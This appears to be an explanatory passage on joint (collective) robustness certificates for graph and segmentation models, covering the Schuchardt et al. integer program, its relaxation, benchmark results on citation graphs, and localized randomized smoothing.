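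Schuchardt and colleagues find this number for larger problems by solving an integer program:

maximise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N

subject to (changes in the region of output n) ≥ pₙ · tₙ for every n, and total changes ≤ r

Here tₙ is 1 if output n might change and 0 otherwise, pₙ is the smallest number of changes for which output n's own certificate fails, and r is the budget. In the example, every pₙ is 2 and r is 3.

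Large programs of this kind are slow to solve, so the researchers allow fractional values. The attacker in the example could then break one and a half regions, which gives a bound of three wrong labels. Fractional values only give the attacker more options, so the certificate remains valid but is looser than the exact answer of two.

The method was tested on graphs of scientific papers linked by citations, where a network assigns a topic to each paper from its words and those of nearby papers. The attacker may delete words from any paper in the graph. On the Citeseer graph, the average certified number of deletions rose from 7.18 with separate certificates to 351.73 with the joint one. Each joint certificate took 0.29 seconds to compute on Citeseer and 336 seconds on PubMed, a larger graph.

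This average weights each budget by the share of papers certified at that budget, so large budgets at which only a few papers are safe can raise it considerably. A comparison on another graph, Cora-ML, is easier to interpret. Separate certificates covered at least half of the papers for up to 6 deletions, and the joint certificate did so for up to 39.

The improvement disappears if every output depends on the whole input. In the small example, three changes anywhere could then break all six outputs. Fischer and colleagues point out that modern segmentation models commonly use information from the whole image. Some perturbations would still be incompatible, for instance if one pixel's label changes only when the image gets brighter and another's only when it gets darker. The integer program can't use this, because it counts the changed values but ignores the direction of each change.

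*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) adapts joint certificates to models in which distant parts of the image still affect an output, but less than nearby parts do. It divides the image into a grid and uses a different noise pattern for each part of the output, with less noise in the parts of the image that matter most to that output. On a segmentation task, this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness than SegCertify for models with an mIoU above 35.3%. The method requires sampling from 15 noise distributions instead of one, so each part of the output gets far fewer samples for the same total.
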